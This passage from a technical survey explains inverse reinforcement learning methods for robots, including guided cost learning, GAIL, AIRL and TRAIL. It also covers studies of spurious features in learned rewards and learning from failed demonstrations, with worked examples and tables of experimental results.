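The estimate of Z is most reliable when q is proportional to exp(−c(τ)). Every w then equals Z, and even one sample gives the right answer. But the cost keeps changing during training, so the best q changes too. Finn and colleagues therefore use the robot's own policy as the sampler and keep improving it under the current cost. The outer algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with a policy that moves at random, or one fitted to the demonstrations.
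2. Run the policy on the robot to collect a few trajectories (five at a time in the simulations).
3. Add them to all the background samples collected so far.
4. Update the cost, using the inner algorithm below.
5. Improve the policy slightly under the new cost, then return to step 2.

The improvement step fits a linear approximation of the dynamics at each time step to the latest trajectories, so it doesn't require an existing model of the robot. It then computes the best linear controller for that approximation. Limiting how much the policy can change in each update keeps it where the approximation holds and prevents it from being optimized too far for an early, poor estimate of the cost.

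*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, by Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), writes the policy's objective as

minimise E[c(τ)] + E[log q(τ)]

The first term favours low-cost trajectories, and the second favours variety. Without the second term, the policy would converge to a single lowest-cost trajectory and no longer be a useful sampler.

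Most earlier methods solved the full control problem again for each candidate cost function. Guided cost learning makes only a small policy update between cost updates, and it uses the same trajectories to improve the policy and estimate Z.

The inner algorithm updates the network with small random batches:

1. Draw a batch of demonstrations.
2. Draw a batch of background samples.
3. Add the demonstrations to the background batch.
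4. Estimate the gradient, update the network and repeat.

Step 3 includes the demonstrations in the background samples, even though the background is meant to contrast with them. Without this step, the network could raise the cost of every sample in the batch indefinitely, and both the estimate of log Z and the loss would fall without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened in practice. Including the demonstrations keeps the estimate of Z from collapsing, because their own cost must stay low.

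The samples come from a series of policies, so the denominator of each importance weight is the average density under all of them. The weights also require the density of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so Finn and colleagues estimate it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to them.

They tested these choices on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from known distributions. The mismatch between learned and true trajectories, measured as KL divergence, was 231 with the true densities of the demonstrations and 273 with the Gaussian estimate, so the approximation made little difference. Leaving out the importance weights, as some earlier work had suggested, gave about the right average trajectory but far too much variation around it. Leaving out the variety term gave no variation at all.

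### How the contrast builds features

The features change because the gradient passes through A and b into the network. Neither algorithm has a separate step for proposing or scoring features. The gradient is non-zero only where the demonstrations and weighted samples differ. If a measurement has the same distribution in both, as with the courier's parcel count, raising its effect on the cost changes both terms of the gradient equally. The network can lower its loss only by computing something that distinguishes the demonstrations from the samples.

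The features needed to distinguish the demonstrations from the samples depend on how good the policy has become. Suppose a sampler starts by always taking the long way, C. C differs from the demonstrated route A only in being longer, so the network learns that steps are costly. Under that cost, the shortcut B is the best route, and the policy starts to take it as it improves. The new samples have fewer steps than the demonstrations, so a cost on steps alone now favours the samples, and the network needs another feature to distinguish A from B. Either lawn or shade would work, because contrasting demonstrations with samples cannot resolve confounding.

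Pouring might go through similar stages, with the demonstrations becoming harder to distinguish from the arm's movements as the policy improves. At first, the arm flails, and distance from the target cup is enough to tell the two apart. Once the arm reaches the cup but spills on the way, the network needs to combine tilt with distance.

MMPBoost also learns from such a contrast, but it never discards a feature, whereas guided cost learning keeps revising the same set. Old distinctions can survive this revision because the old samples stay in the background set. If an update gave the flailing trajectories a low cost again, their weights would grow and training would raise their cost. The disadvantage is that a list of 100 network outputs is hard to interpret, unlike a tree that splits on speed and police cars.

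### Why fixed samples do worse

In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Boularias, Kober and Peters had already estimated the gradient from samples, using a linear reward and a fixed sampling policy. Their method finds the trajectory distribution closest to that of a baseline policy while matching the demonstrated features to within a tolerance. The solution multiplies the baseline probability of each trajectory by exp(θ · f(τ)), where θ holds the reward weights. The transition probabilities appear in both the target and the sampling distribution, so they cancel from the importance weights, and the learner needs no model of the environment. The tolerance has the same effect as an L1 penalty on θ.

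This worked well when the features were informative. Boularias and colleagues simulated the children's toy in which a player swings a ball into a cup, using ten recorded human successes as demonstrations. They defined 29 features, including whether the ball is in the cup, and gave each a separate weight in each of ten time windows, for 290 weights in all. Policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories.

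If a neural network replaces such features, a fixed sampler leaves the learner at the first stage of the courier example. If the samples only take C, a cost on steps separates them perfectly from the demonstrations, and more samples of C add nothing. Lecture slides by Shkurti, in *Imitation Learning for Robotics*, also point out that the estimate of Z is biased if the sampler never produces some of the low-cost trajectories. If it produces them rarely, the slides add, a few samples dominate the estimate, or possibly just one in high dimensions. The robot trajectories in these experiments have 100 time steps, so if the weights of two trajectories differ by a factor of 1.1 per step, they differ by a factor of almost 14,000 overall.

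Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with other methods on three simulated tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep with a seven-joint arm. They used the same kind of neural cost for relative entropy IRL and for the method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues, which samples near the demonstrations. They also tried two fixed samplers, one random and one fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning generally did better, especially on the harder tasks, and extra samples mostly did not help the other methods. The demonstrations came from policies trained with the same policy optimiser that guided cost learning uses, which may have slightly favoured it.

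### Two regularisers

A network with thousands of parameters can separate a few dozen demonstrations from the samples in many ways, most of them useless. Penalising large weights is often too weak a remedy, because some weights affect the cost far more than others. Finn and colleagues instead penalised how the cost behaves over time. Their first regulariser applies to demonstrations and samples:

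g_lcr(τ) = Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

The local constant rate (lcr) regulariser penalises a cost for changing at an uneven rate. A cost that falls from 10 to 8, 6 and 4 gets no penalty, because it changes by the same amount at every step. One that falls from 10 to 9, 3 and 2 gets a penalty of 50. The regulariser is based on the assumption that a good cost changes steadily, so it discourages features that change abruptly. This assumption fits poorly when a single instant decides the outcome, such as the moment a plate hits the rack. Finn and colleagues accept that a sharp change is sometimes preferable, but they found slowly changing costs adequate for all their tasks.

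The second regulariser applies only to demonstrations:

g_mono(τ) = Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]²

The monotonic regulariser assumes that the task is to reach a goal once and that the demonstrator makes steady progress towards it. Stirring and walking don't fit this assumption, because the demonstrator keeps returning to the same states, so a cost that depends only on the state can't fall at every step. Finn and colleagues say the term encourages the cost to fall at every step, but the printed formula is weaker and penalises only rises of more than 1.

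Guided Cost Learning tested each regulariser by running the reaching and peg tasks without it, using two starting policies for each task. The first regulariser improved results in all four settings, and without it the peg never went into the hole. The second helped in three of the four.

### Placing dishes and pouring almonds

The real-robot experiments used one arm of a PR2, a research robot with seven joints in each arm. People demonstrated each task by moving the arm by hand. The main text lists 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but an appendix lists 20 for the first task and 30 for the second.

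In the first task, the robot had to put a plate into a particular slot of a dish rack without breaking the plate. The demonstrations covered nine slot positions along a 43-centimetre rack, and the robot learned on a tenth. Finn and colleagues had tried writing a cost function for this task by hand, but the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

In the second task, the robot had to carry a cup of 15 almonds to another cup and pour them in. The success rate is the share of almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two positions of that cup. On this task, the researchers also tried a cost without learned features, in which y is the raw state x. They call this cost affine because the expression inside the squared norm is Ax + b.

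| Task and cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own policy | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Guided cost learning also used fewer samples to learn the cost. It used 90 samples for the dish, compared with 100, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions, compared with 150 for each.

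The affine cost probably failed because it is shaped like a bowl or a trough. Along the bottom of a trough, tilt can only change in proportion to distance, so a cup that ends up tilted would start tipping on the way. A good pour keeps the cup upright until it arrives and then rotates it. The network could learn this rule, which depends on a combination of tilt and distance.

The dish result shows less about feature learning, because the researchers had already supplied the most important feature by giving the cost network the gripper's position and velocity relative to the correct slot. This input moves with the slot, which probably also explains why new policies trained on the finished cost worked at other slots.

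In the pouring task, the policy trained during cost learning put about 13 of the 15 almonds into the cup. When Finn and colleagues froze the cost and trained a new policy on it, only about five went in. They conclude that for complex skills, the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, near the trajectories that the sampler has visited. A policy trained alongside the cost stays in that region, while one trained from scratch has to pass through states where the cost is uninformative.

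"Guided Cost Learning" recommends keeping the policy, discarding the cost, and running the whole procedure again for each new cup position. It suggests that practising at the new position may show the learner what separates success from failure there. This is acceptable for anyone who wants a robot that pours, though it takes about a hundred more trials. The 34% is more relevant to whether the network found what the demonstrators cared about, and it is low.

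### Visual features from a separate network

The robot could locate the target cup only through its camera, but the cost network never saw an image. It received features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, designed the autoencoder to record where things are. Its first layers turn an image into a set of maps, each showing how strongly some learned pattern appears at each pixel. For each map, the network converts the responses aᵢⱼ into probabilities and computes the average position:

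sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ/α) / Σ exp(a/α), position = (Σ i·sᵢⱼ, Σ j·sᵢⱼ)

The sums run over all pixels, and α is a learned number that sets how much the strongest response dominates. Each map becomes a single point, usually where its pattern is strongest. The network must then rebuild a small greyscale version of the image from these points alone, so the points tend to fall on moving objects. A penalty on sudden changes in a point's velocity has the same form as the local constant rate regulariser.

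Some points track lighting or noise instead of objects, so the method keeps a point only if its pattern stays clearly visible throughout a two-second recording of the finished task. In an earlier task, where the robot scooped up a bag of rice, 3 of 16 points passed this test. For pouring, Finn and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 3,000 images from the demonstrations and kept two points.

Unlike the rest of the method, the autoencoder doesn't compare demonstrations with anything else. It learns features that help to reconstruct an image, and this goal can conflict with that of the rest of the method. A small object that matters a great deal to the task may change few pixels, and so never get a feature point. When the robot had to push a toy block, another autoencoder reconstructed images more accurately than the spatial one, with an error of 5.3 against 6.0, but its features made the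 controller unstable. With the spatial autoencoder's features, the robot brought the block to within 0.9 centimetres of the target on average, though the controller became unstable without the pruning step.

Finn and colleagues also tried to learn the pouring cost directly from pixels, but this failed because the images allowed too many solutions. Images from demonstrations can differ greatly from those the robot collects on its own, particularly when a person guides the arm by hand. A network trained to distinguish the two sets could use any of these differences, even those unrelated to pouring.

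### Reviews and later work

Reviewers for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, raised several of these issues in 2016. One objected to the word "deep" in the subtitle, since two small hidden layers are shallow by the field's standards, and doubted whether the gradient would work in larger networks. Another found little scientific novelty, because sampled IRL, neural costs and the policy optimiser all existed already, and asked whether replacing the linear cost of earlier methods with a network might be enough. The published experiments largely answer this, since relative entropy IRL failed both robot tasks with the same kind of network. Changing the sampler therefore seems to matter. The same reviewer wanted a scientific justification for relying on the policy when the cost fails, but the paper offers only a hypothesis. A third reviewer called the evaluation convincing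 but wondered whether updating cost and policy in turn could trap both in a poor solution, and the paper gives no guarantee against this.

Later researchers have made the sampling more efficient. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* generates its background trajectories by solving a control problem instead of sampling at random, and adjusts each one's influence on Z separately, so it can work with a small set. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) removed the need to collect a whole batch before each update. The original loss contains log Z, which doesn't split into one term per observation because it is the logarithm of a sum. They replaced the loss with an upper bound that does split this way, so they can update the network as each new observation of the demonstrator arrives. They report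 better results than several leading IRL methods on simulated benchmarks.

Progress on images has come mostly from better representations, so methods still partly separate the visual network from the cost network. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method that learns from video without working directly on raw pixels, and *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) credits later gains in imitation learning to learned world models and contrastive training of visual features. Researchers are still studying how to learn rewards for real robots from a few demonstrations, as in *Beyond Pixels* (2026).

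Whether a finished cost can train a new policy is still uncertain. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks on images with the true reward as the label, which gives far more information than demonstrations do. The networks still relied on spurious correlations. One of the learned rewards trained good policies in its original environment but would have failed completely in a modified one. McKinney and colleagues, however, cite an IRL method by Ni and colleagues whose retrained policies matched the expert. McKinney's group also ran preference-based experiments in a small world with two rooms. Many policies retrained with a single reward network did much worse than the original, because the network gave high rewards to places absent from its data. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every retrained policy then did at least as well as the original. The group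 warns that this result may not hold for larger problems.

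## Adversarial methods and misleading differences

Guided cost learning lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the policy's own trajectories. Many later methods get a similar effect by training a classifier to distinguish the two. They borrow the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces samples and a discriminator network estimates the probability that a sample is real. The generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies as real. In imitation learning, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real data. The discriminator supplies the whole reward in these adversarial methods, whereas each classifier that MMPBoost trained on planned and demonstrated paths added only one feature.

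### How a discriminator can contain a cost

Suppose the demonstrator produces a trajectory τ with probability p(τ), the policy produces it with probability q(τ), and the discriminator sees equal numbers of each. Its most accurate output is then

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

Finn and colleagues noted that if the learner can compute q, the network only has to estimate p. They replaced p with the maximum-entropy model, p̂(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z, and trained the cost c and the number Z by ordinary classification. The logarithm of the odds D/(1 − D) is then −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). The only change to a standard classifier is to subtract log q(τ) from the network's output.

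This classifier turns out to be guided cost learning in another form. Let m(τ) = ½p̂(τ) + ½q(τ), and let μ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. Apart from terms that contain neither c nor Z, the classification loss is

log Z + E_p[c(τ)] + 2E_μ[log m(τ)]

Setting its derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_μ[exp(−c(τ)) / m(τ)]

This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, with the demonstrations included among the background samples. The derivative with respect to the network's weights θ is

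E_p[dc/dθ] − E_μ[(p̂/m) · dc/dθ]

which is the guided cost learning gradient. The policy's objective matches too. If the policy minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own trajectories, it minimises E_q[c] + E_q[log q] plus a constant. The one difference is that guided cost learning fitted a Gaussian to the demonstrations to estimate their density, while this version uses the current model p̂.

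The table applies this to a courier who sometimes makes mistakes, with true costs of 6, 7 and 8. The early policy takes the long way on eight trips out of ten, and the final policy matches the courier.

| Route | Courier's probability | Early policy's probability | D, early policy | D, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

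With either policy, multiplying the odds D/(1 − D) by q gives the courier's probabilities. Their negative logarithms are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which are the true costs minus a constant. The costs can't be recovered from D without q. For example, once the policy matches the courier's probabilities, D is 0.5 for every route, whatever the courier wants.

### GAIL: imitation without a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which uses the ordinary discriminator, without q. GAIL learns a policy and discards the discriminator at the end.

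Ho and Ermon were partly responding to the weakness of feature matching that the coin-flipping courier illustrates. They concluded that methods with a fixed list of features imitate well only if someone designs the features very carefully.

Their alternative is to match the occupancy measure ρ, which records the discounted time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expectation for every feature of states and actions, including features nobody thought of. The coin-flipping courier fails this test because route A never crosses the lawn.

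Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the result amounts to finding the policy π that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

Here ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, H is the policy's entropy, and ψ is the penalty that the IRL step places on cost functions. The function ψ*, derived from ψ, measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from ρ_E. If ψ is the same for all cost functions, the two must match exactly. This is impractical with few demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair absent from them. If ψ is infinite for any cost function not built from a given list of features, the result is feature matching.

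GAIL's penalty allows any cost that is negative everywhere, but grows large if the cost of the demonstrated pairs gets close to zero. Up to a constant, the disagreement is then the best score a classifier can achieve:

max over D of E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))]

Each round of GAIL collects trajectories, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and takes one small step on the policy with log(1 − D) as the cost.

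On the harder of nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On Ant, a four-legged robot, two methods with linear cost functions did worse than random actions. However, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one reaching task, and GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training a policy on the true reward.

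### AIRL: separating the reward from shaping

A policy copied by GAIL is of little use if the environment changes. To obtain a reward that would still work, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the discriminator that includes the policy's probability. They first tried the version of Finn and colleagues, which classifies whole trajectories, and found that it overfitted and learned poorly. Their method, AIRL, classifies single steps instead:

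D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s))

If f can be any function of the state and action, the best f is log π_E(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. This is a valid reward, given by Cao and colleagues' formula with λ = 1 and v = 0. But it rewards the learner for copying the demonstrator's actions, even if a new wall makes those actions pointless.

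The underlying problem is shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged for any function Φ of the state. Without discounting, these bonuses cancel along a route to leave Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is the same for every route between the depot and the address. But a learned reward might give a bonus for turning left at the fountain because left used to lead to a state with a higher Φ. If the streets change and left leads elsewhere, the bonus remains but no longer cancels.

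AIRL therefore gives shaping its own term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Both g and h are neural networks. The learner keeps g as the reward and discards h. In a deterministic environment, the ideal g is the true reward and the ideal h is the value of the state, each up to an additive constant.

This result requires a true reward that depends only on the state, such as a penalty for lawn cells rather than for left turns. The demonstrator must follow the maximum-entropy model, and training must reach its optimum. All the environment's states must also be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. A chessboard on which the agent has to move to a neighbouring square every turn fails this condition, because white squares lead only to black ones and vice versa. A bonus on black squares would then have no effect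 on behaviour, since every path alternates colours. If the agent could also stay put, the colours would be linked and the bonus would affect its behaviour.

Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that a reward that gives the right behaviour under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state. But restricting the reward to states can hurt ordinary imitation. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that depended on states and actions but 892 with one that depended on states alone, possibly because the true reward also penalises torque.

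In their transfer tests, they froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it in a changed environment. In a small random environment with 16 states, the state-only reward produced optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities, while a reward that depended on both states and actions produced behaviour barely better than random. In a maze whose wall had been moved to the other side, only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently.

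The hardest test used Ant, with its two front legs shrunk and disabled after the reward was learned. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | True return on the disabled Ant |
|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, states and actions | −44.8 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, states only | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, reused | −58.8 |
| AIRL, states only | 130.3 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

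The AIRL policy made the robot turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, while the policies from the other learned methods didn't move it forward at all. The AIRL policy still earned only 41% of the return achievable with the true reward.

These tests changed how the agent moves but did not change which features occur together. Lawn and shade are both properties of the state, so a reward function g trained on recorded trips through the old town could reward shade instead of penalising lawn. Fu's theorem avoids this only by assuming the learner knows the demonstrator's exact choice probabilities in every state.

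### Memorised blocks and painted grippers

As a policy trains, it comes to resemble the demonstrator in the ways that matter for the task. The remaining differences are increasingly irrelevant to the task, but the discriminator still uses them to lower its loss. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed how much this harms a robot's learning from demonstrations on camera.

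In one study, researchers recorded 100 human demonstrations of each task on simulated robot arms. One task was to lift a red block. GAIL learned to do this, but failed when the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks. GAIL's discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations. On 25 new demonstrations, its output fell below 0.5, so it classified successful human lifts as the robot's own attempts.

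A general penalty on complexity can't solve this, because the discriminator needs block positions to judge whether the robot is lifting the red one. Żołna and colleagues made the irrelevant positions uninformative by starting the robot's practice episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that starting positions had the same distribution in both. A GAIL variant then did much better, even when they tested it from ordinary starting positions. This remedy works for the same reason that the courier's parcel count gets no weight, but it requires someone to identify the misleading feature and control it.

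The paper's main method, TRAIL, needs less specific knowledge. It collects images in which only irrelevant features could distinguish the demonstrator from the robot. The first ten frames of each episode work well because neither has done anything yet. If the discriminator classifies these frames correctly at least half the time, training reverses its objective on them, so the discriminator unlearns the features it was using. TRAIL also ends practice episodes early when they start to look successful, because otherwise the discriminator would have to distinguish successful demonstrations from successful practice episodes.

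The table compares TRAIL with GAIL plus the same early stopping. It lists the best average reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Augmentation randomly changes the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images, among other distortions.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL, early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
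| Lift with extra blocks | GAIL, early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, constraining the discriminator helped a lot, but only when combined with augmentation. TRAIL also worked when the researchers changed the gripper's colour between the demonstrations and the robot's practice. However, the first frames reveal only differences present from the start, so they would not show if the human operator moved the arm more jerkily than the policy does.

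Another experiment shows why a policy's success may not mean that the reward trained alongside it is good. The researchers gave the robot a reward of 1 for every frame from a demonstration and 0 for every frame of its own, so the reward contained no information about which of the robot's own actions were better. The robot still earned about half of TRAIL's reward on the simple lifting task, presumably because its training also replayed the demonstrations, but it learned nothing when the extra blocks were present.

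### High accuracy and bad rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons. The data are pairs of trajectories, with the better one in each pair labeled. The probability that trajectory B is labeled better than trajectory A is exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is a trajectory's total reward. This is the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories to choose from.

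The researchers generated trajectories by adding different amounts of noise to a trained policy and labelled them using the true reward. They fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons, tested it on comparisons between new trajectories, and then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
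| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the policies didn't fail for lack of training. In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from in front, so the network could use signed distance instead of actual distance. Both measures fall together as a spoon moves from 20 centimetres in front of the mouth to 0. At 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the actual distance is 10, but the signed distance is −10, which scores better than reaching the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

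In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun, because high speeds happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the training data. Spinning also took the arm far outside the range of that data. Removing joint angles and velocities, which don't affect the true reward, greatly improved performance. The policy did worse as the network received more of these irrelevant inputs. Removing inputs doesn't help with feeding, where the network misuses an input it needs. Trajectories that overshoot the mouth would separate the two kinds of distance. Tien and colleagues suggest asking for new comparisons during training to get this sort of coverage.

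A missing feature caused a similar failure. Without information about the food on the spoon, the learned reward led to a 4% success rate, compared with 97.3% when the network had that information. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the same information, so the missing feature impaired reward learning, not control of the arm.

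Scratching needed a feature that combined three conditions, because the robot had to touch the right spot, move far enough from its last contact and not press too hard. The network received all these components as inputs, but more data, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs didn't produce a working reward. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

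Accuracy on held-out comparisons did little to predict these problems. With noisy labels, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data made performance even worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the general problem reward confusion, and compares it to an agent in the game CoinRun that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Unlike Tien's agents, however, the CoinRun agent trained on the true reward rather than a faulty one.

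### Requiring a reward that holds across demonstrators

Demonstrators who share a goal often differ in their habits. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, used these differences to filter out spurious features. Their method learns from demonstrations, but keeps each demonstrator's trajectories separate instead of pooling them. It then adds a penalty for each demonstrator e:

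‖E_e[φ] − E_model[φ]‖²

The penalty is the squared gap between each demonstrator's average features and the model's. Training the network that computes φ with this penalty discourages features on which no single model can match every demonstrator.

Suppose three couriers avoid lawns, and only the first walks past a bakery. Their bakery counts are 1, 0 and 0. A shared model can do no better than an average count of ⅓, which leaves a total penalty of ⅔, and the network can reduce this penalty only by giving the bakery less influence. The lawn count is zero for all three, so a model that avoids lawns incurs no penalty on it. But if all three couriers work in the old town, their shade counts also agree, and the penalty doesn't remove shade. The method can filter out habits that vary between demonstrators, but not a misleading correlation that all of them share.

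A common alternative is to concentrate on whichever demonstrator the reward explains worst. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that this can fit the reward to one person's quirks.

The first test of the penalty used a grid where three groups of demonstrators took different paths to the same corner. One group supplied most of the data, though the paper gives the group sizes as 40, 10 and 1 in one place and 400, 25 and 3 in another. In a visual comparison, the ordinary maximum-entropy reward overfitted to the recorded paths, while the penalised one accounted for all three groups.

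They then added the penalty to AIRL, GAIL and one other adversarial method on five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per robot. After learning a reward, they trained new policies on it with altered body mass, joint range, motor range or friction. The penalty improved true returns for all three methods, most clearly on Ant, Walker2d and the humanoid. Across a wide range of changes in body mass, AIRL did better with the penalty on three of the five robots and no worse on the other two.

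These gains probably overstate what a user could expect. The researchers chose the penalty strength separately for each robot and reported the best settings, which requires knowing the true reward. The demonstrators also differed only through random noise in their actions, so there were no real habits to filter out. TRAIL's experiments did include known spurious features, but they scored only the policy trained alongside the discriminator. Neither set of experiments froze a reward and then changed a known spurious feature.

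AIRL leaves actions out of the reward to make it independent of the dynamics, but Ovinnikov's causal analysis implies that this can create a spurious link between who gave a demonstration and whether a step counts as good.

More varied data can be a simpler remedy. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, studied models that score a robot's progress through a task. Researchers can use changes in this score as a reward. The paper warns that a model trained on time labels can confuse progress with elapsed time, since both rise together in a smooth demonstration. The team collected 3,156 episodes, including some in which the robot dropped an object or grasped at nothing and then recovered. During a mistake, the target score falls as time passes, which helps separate progress from elapsed time. Their model tracked progress more accurately than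 a leading earlier model, but it also had a better visual memory, which may explain some of the gain. Within each error-free stage, the target still rises steadily with time. Mistakes were also unevenly spread, with 400 marked in the bottle-scanning task but only 18 in the parcel-handling task, so the parcel-handling data do much less to separate progress from time.

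## Learning features from several kinds of behaviour

A learner with one demonstrator needs another source of behaviour to compare with the demonstrations. Jetchev and Toussaint added noise to recorded poses, guided cost learning used the robot's own attempts, and Baimukashev and colleagues trained a clumsy policy. Such alternatives can differ from the demonstrations in ways unrelated to the task.

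Another option is to record a second behaviour class, meaning a group of trajectories that share a goal, skill level or outcome. If one class succeeded and the other failed, a feature that differs between them is a good candidate for the reward. This assumes that the label separating the classes reflects a difference relevant to the reward, but classes usually differ in other ways too.

### Success and failure

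Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, added failed demonstrations to the maximum-entropy model. Learner drivers produce failures anyway, and failing on purpose is often easier than succeeding. Earlier IRL methods had treated failures as noise and filtered them out. The new method, IRLF, looks for the policy π that maximises

H(π) + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

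subject to two conditions for every feature k:

μₖ(π | S) = μ̂ₖ(S) and μₖ(π | F) − μ̂ₖ(F) = zₖ

Here H is the policy's entropy, and μ̂(S) and μ̂(F) are the average feature totals of the successes and the failures. μ(π | S) is the policy's feature expectations when it starts where the successes started, and μ(π | F) is its feature expectations when it starts where the failures started. The policy must therefore match the successes, while z measures how far it is from the failures. The best θₖ is zₖ/λ, which turns the last two terms of the objective into ‖z‖²/(2λ). This term is a bonus for the policy's squared distance from the failures, and a smaller λ makes it larger.

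The learned reward is (w_S + w_F) · φ. Each round computes a policy for the current reward and then updates both sets of weights, where α is the step size:

w_S ← w_S − α(μ(π | S) − μ̂(S))

w_F ← (μ(π | F) − μ̂(F)) / λ

Suppose the courier's successful trips all follow route A, and a trainee's trips along the shortcut, B, all end in complaints. The table shows one update with λ = 10, starting from the policy that takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

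| Feature | Successes | Failures | Expected by the model | Push from successes, before α | w_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 4 | 5.69 | +0.31 | +0.17 |
| Lawn cells | 0 | 3 | 0.73 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| Shaded cells | 4 | 0 | 3.02 | +0.98 | +0.30 |
| Parcels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The failures correctly increase the penalty on lawn, but they also make walking and shade more attractive, because the trainee's trips were short and sunny. The label "failed" applies to a whole trip, so IRLF adjusts the weight of every feature on which the trip differs from the current policy. The failures don't change the weight on parcel count, because the trainee delivered the parcel too.

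Under this objective, if the successes and failures start in the same states, the failures can speed up learning but can't change the best policy. Matching the successes already fixes the policy's feature expectations in both conditions, so every zₖ is a constant.

Failures can change the best policy when they start in a different place from the successes. Suppose the trainee's failed trip followed route E in the second yard, where no successful trip took place. Route E has 3 lawn cells and 4 shaded cells, so the failure lowers the weights on both. The successes in the old town still require a penalty on lawn or a bonus on shade, so the two sets of trips together favour the penalty on lawn. How far the weights move depends on λ, which the user must choose.

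Shiarlis and colleagues tested IRLF on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. They wrote one reward to generate successes and another to generate failures, and varied how the two were related. In one version, the failures only hit the obstacle. In another, they also reached the target. In a third, the successes ignored the obstacle and only the failures showed that it mattered. After 60 updates, IRLF scored higher than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the reward used to generate the successes in all three versions. In one example, IRLF learned a low reward around the obstacle, where the ordinary method's reward was flat.

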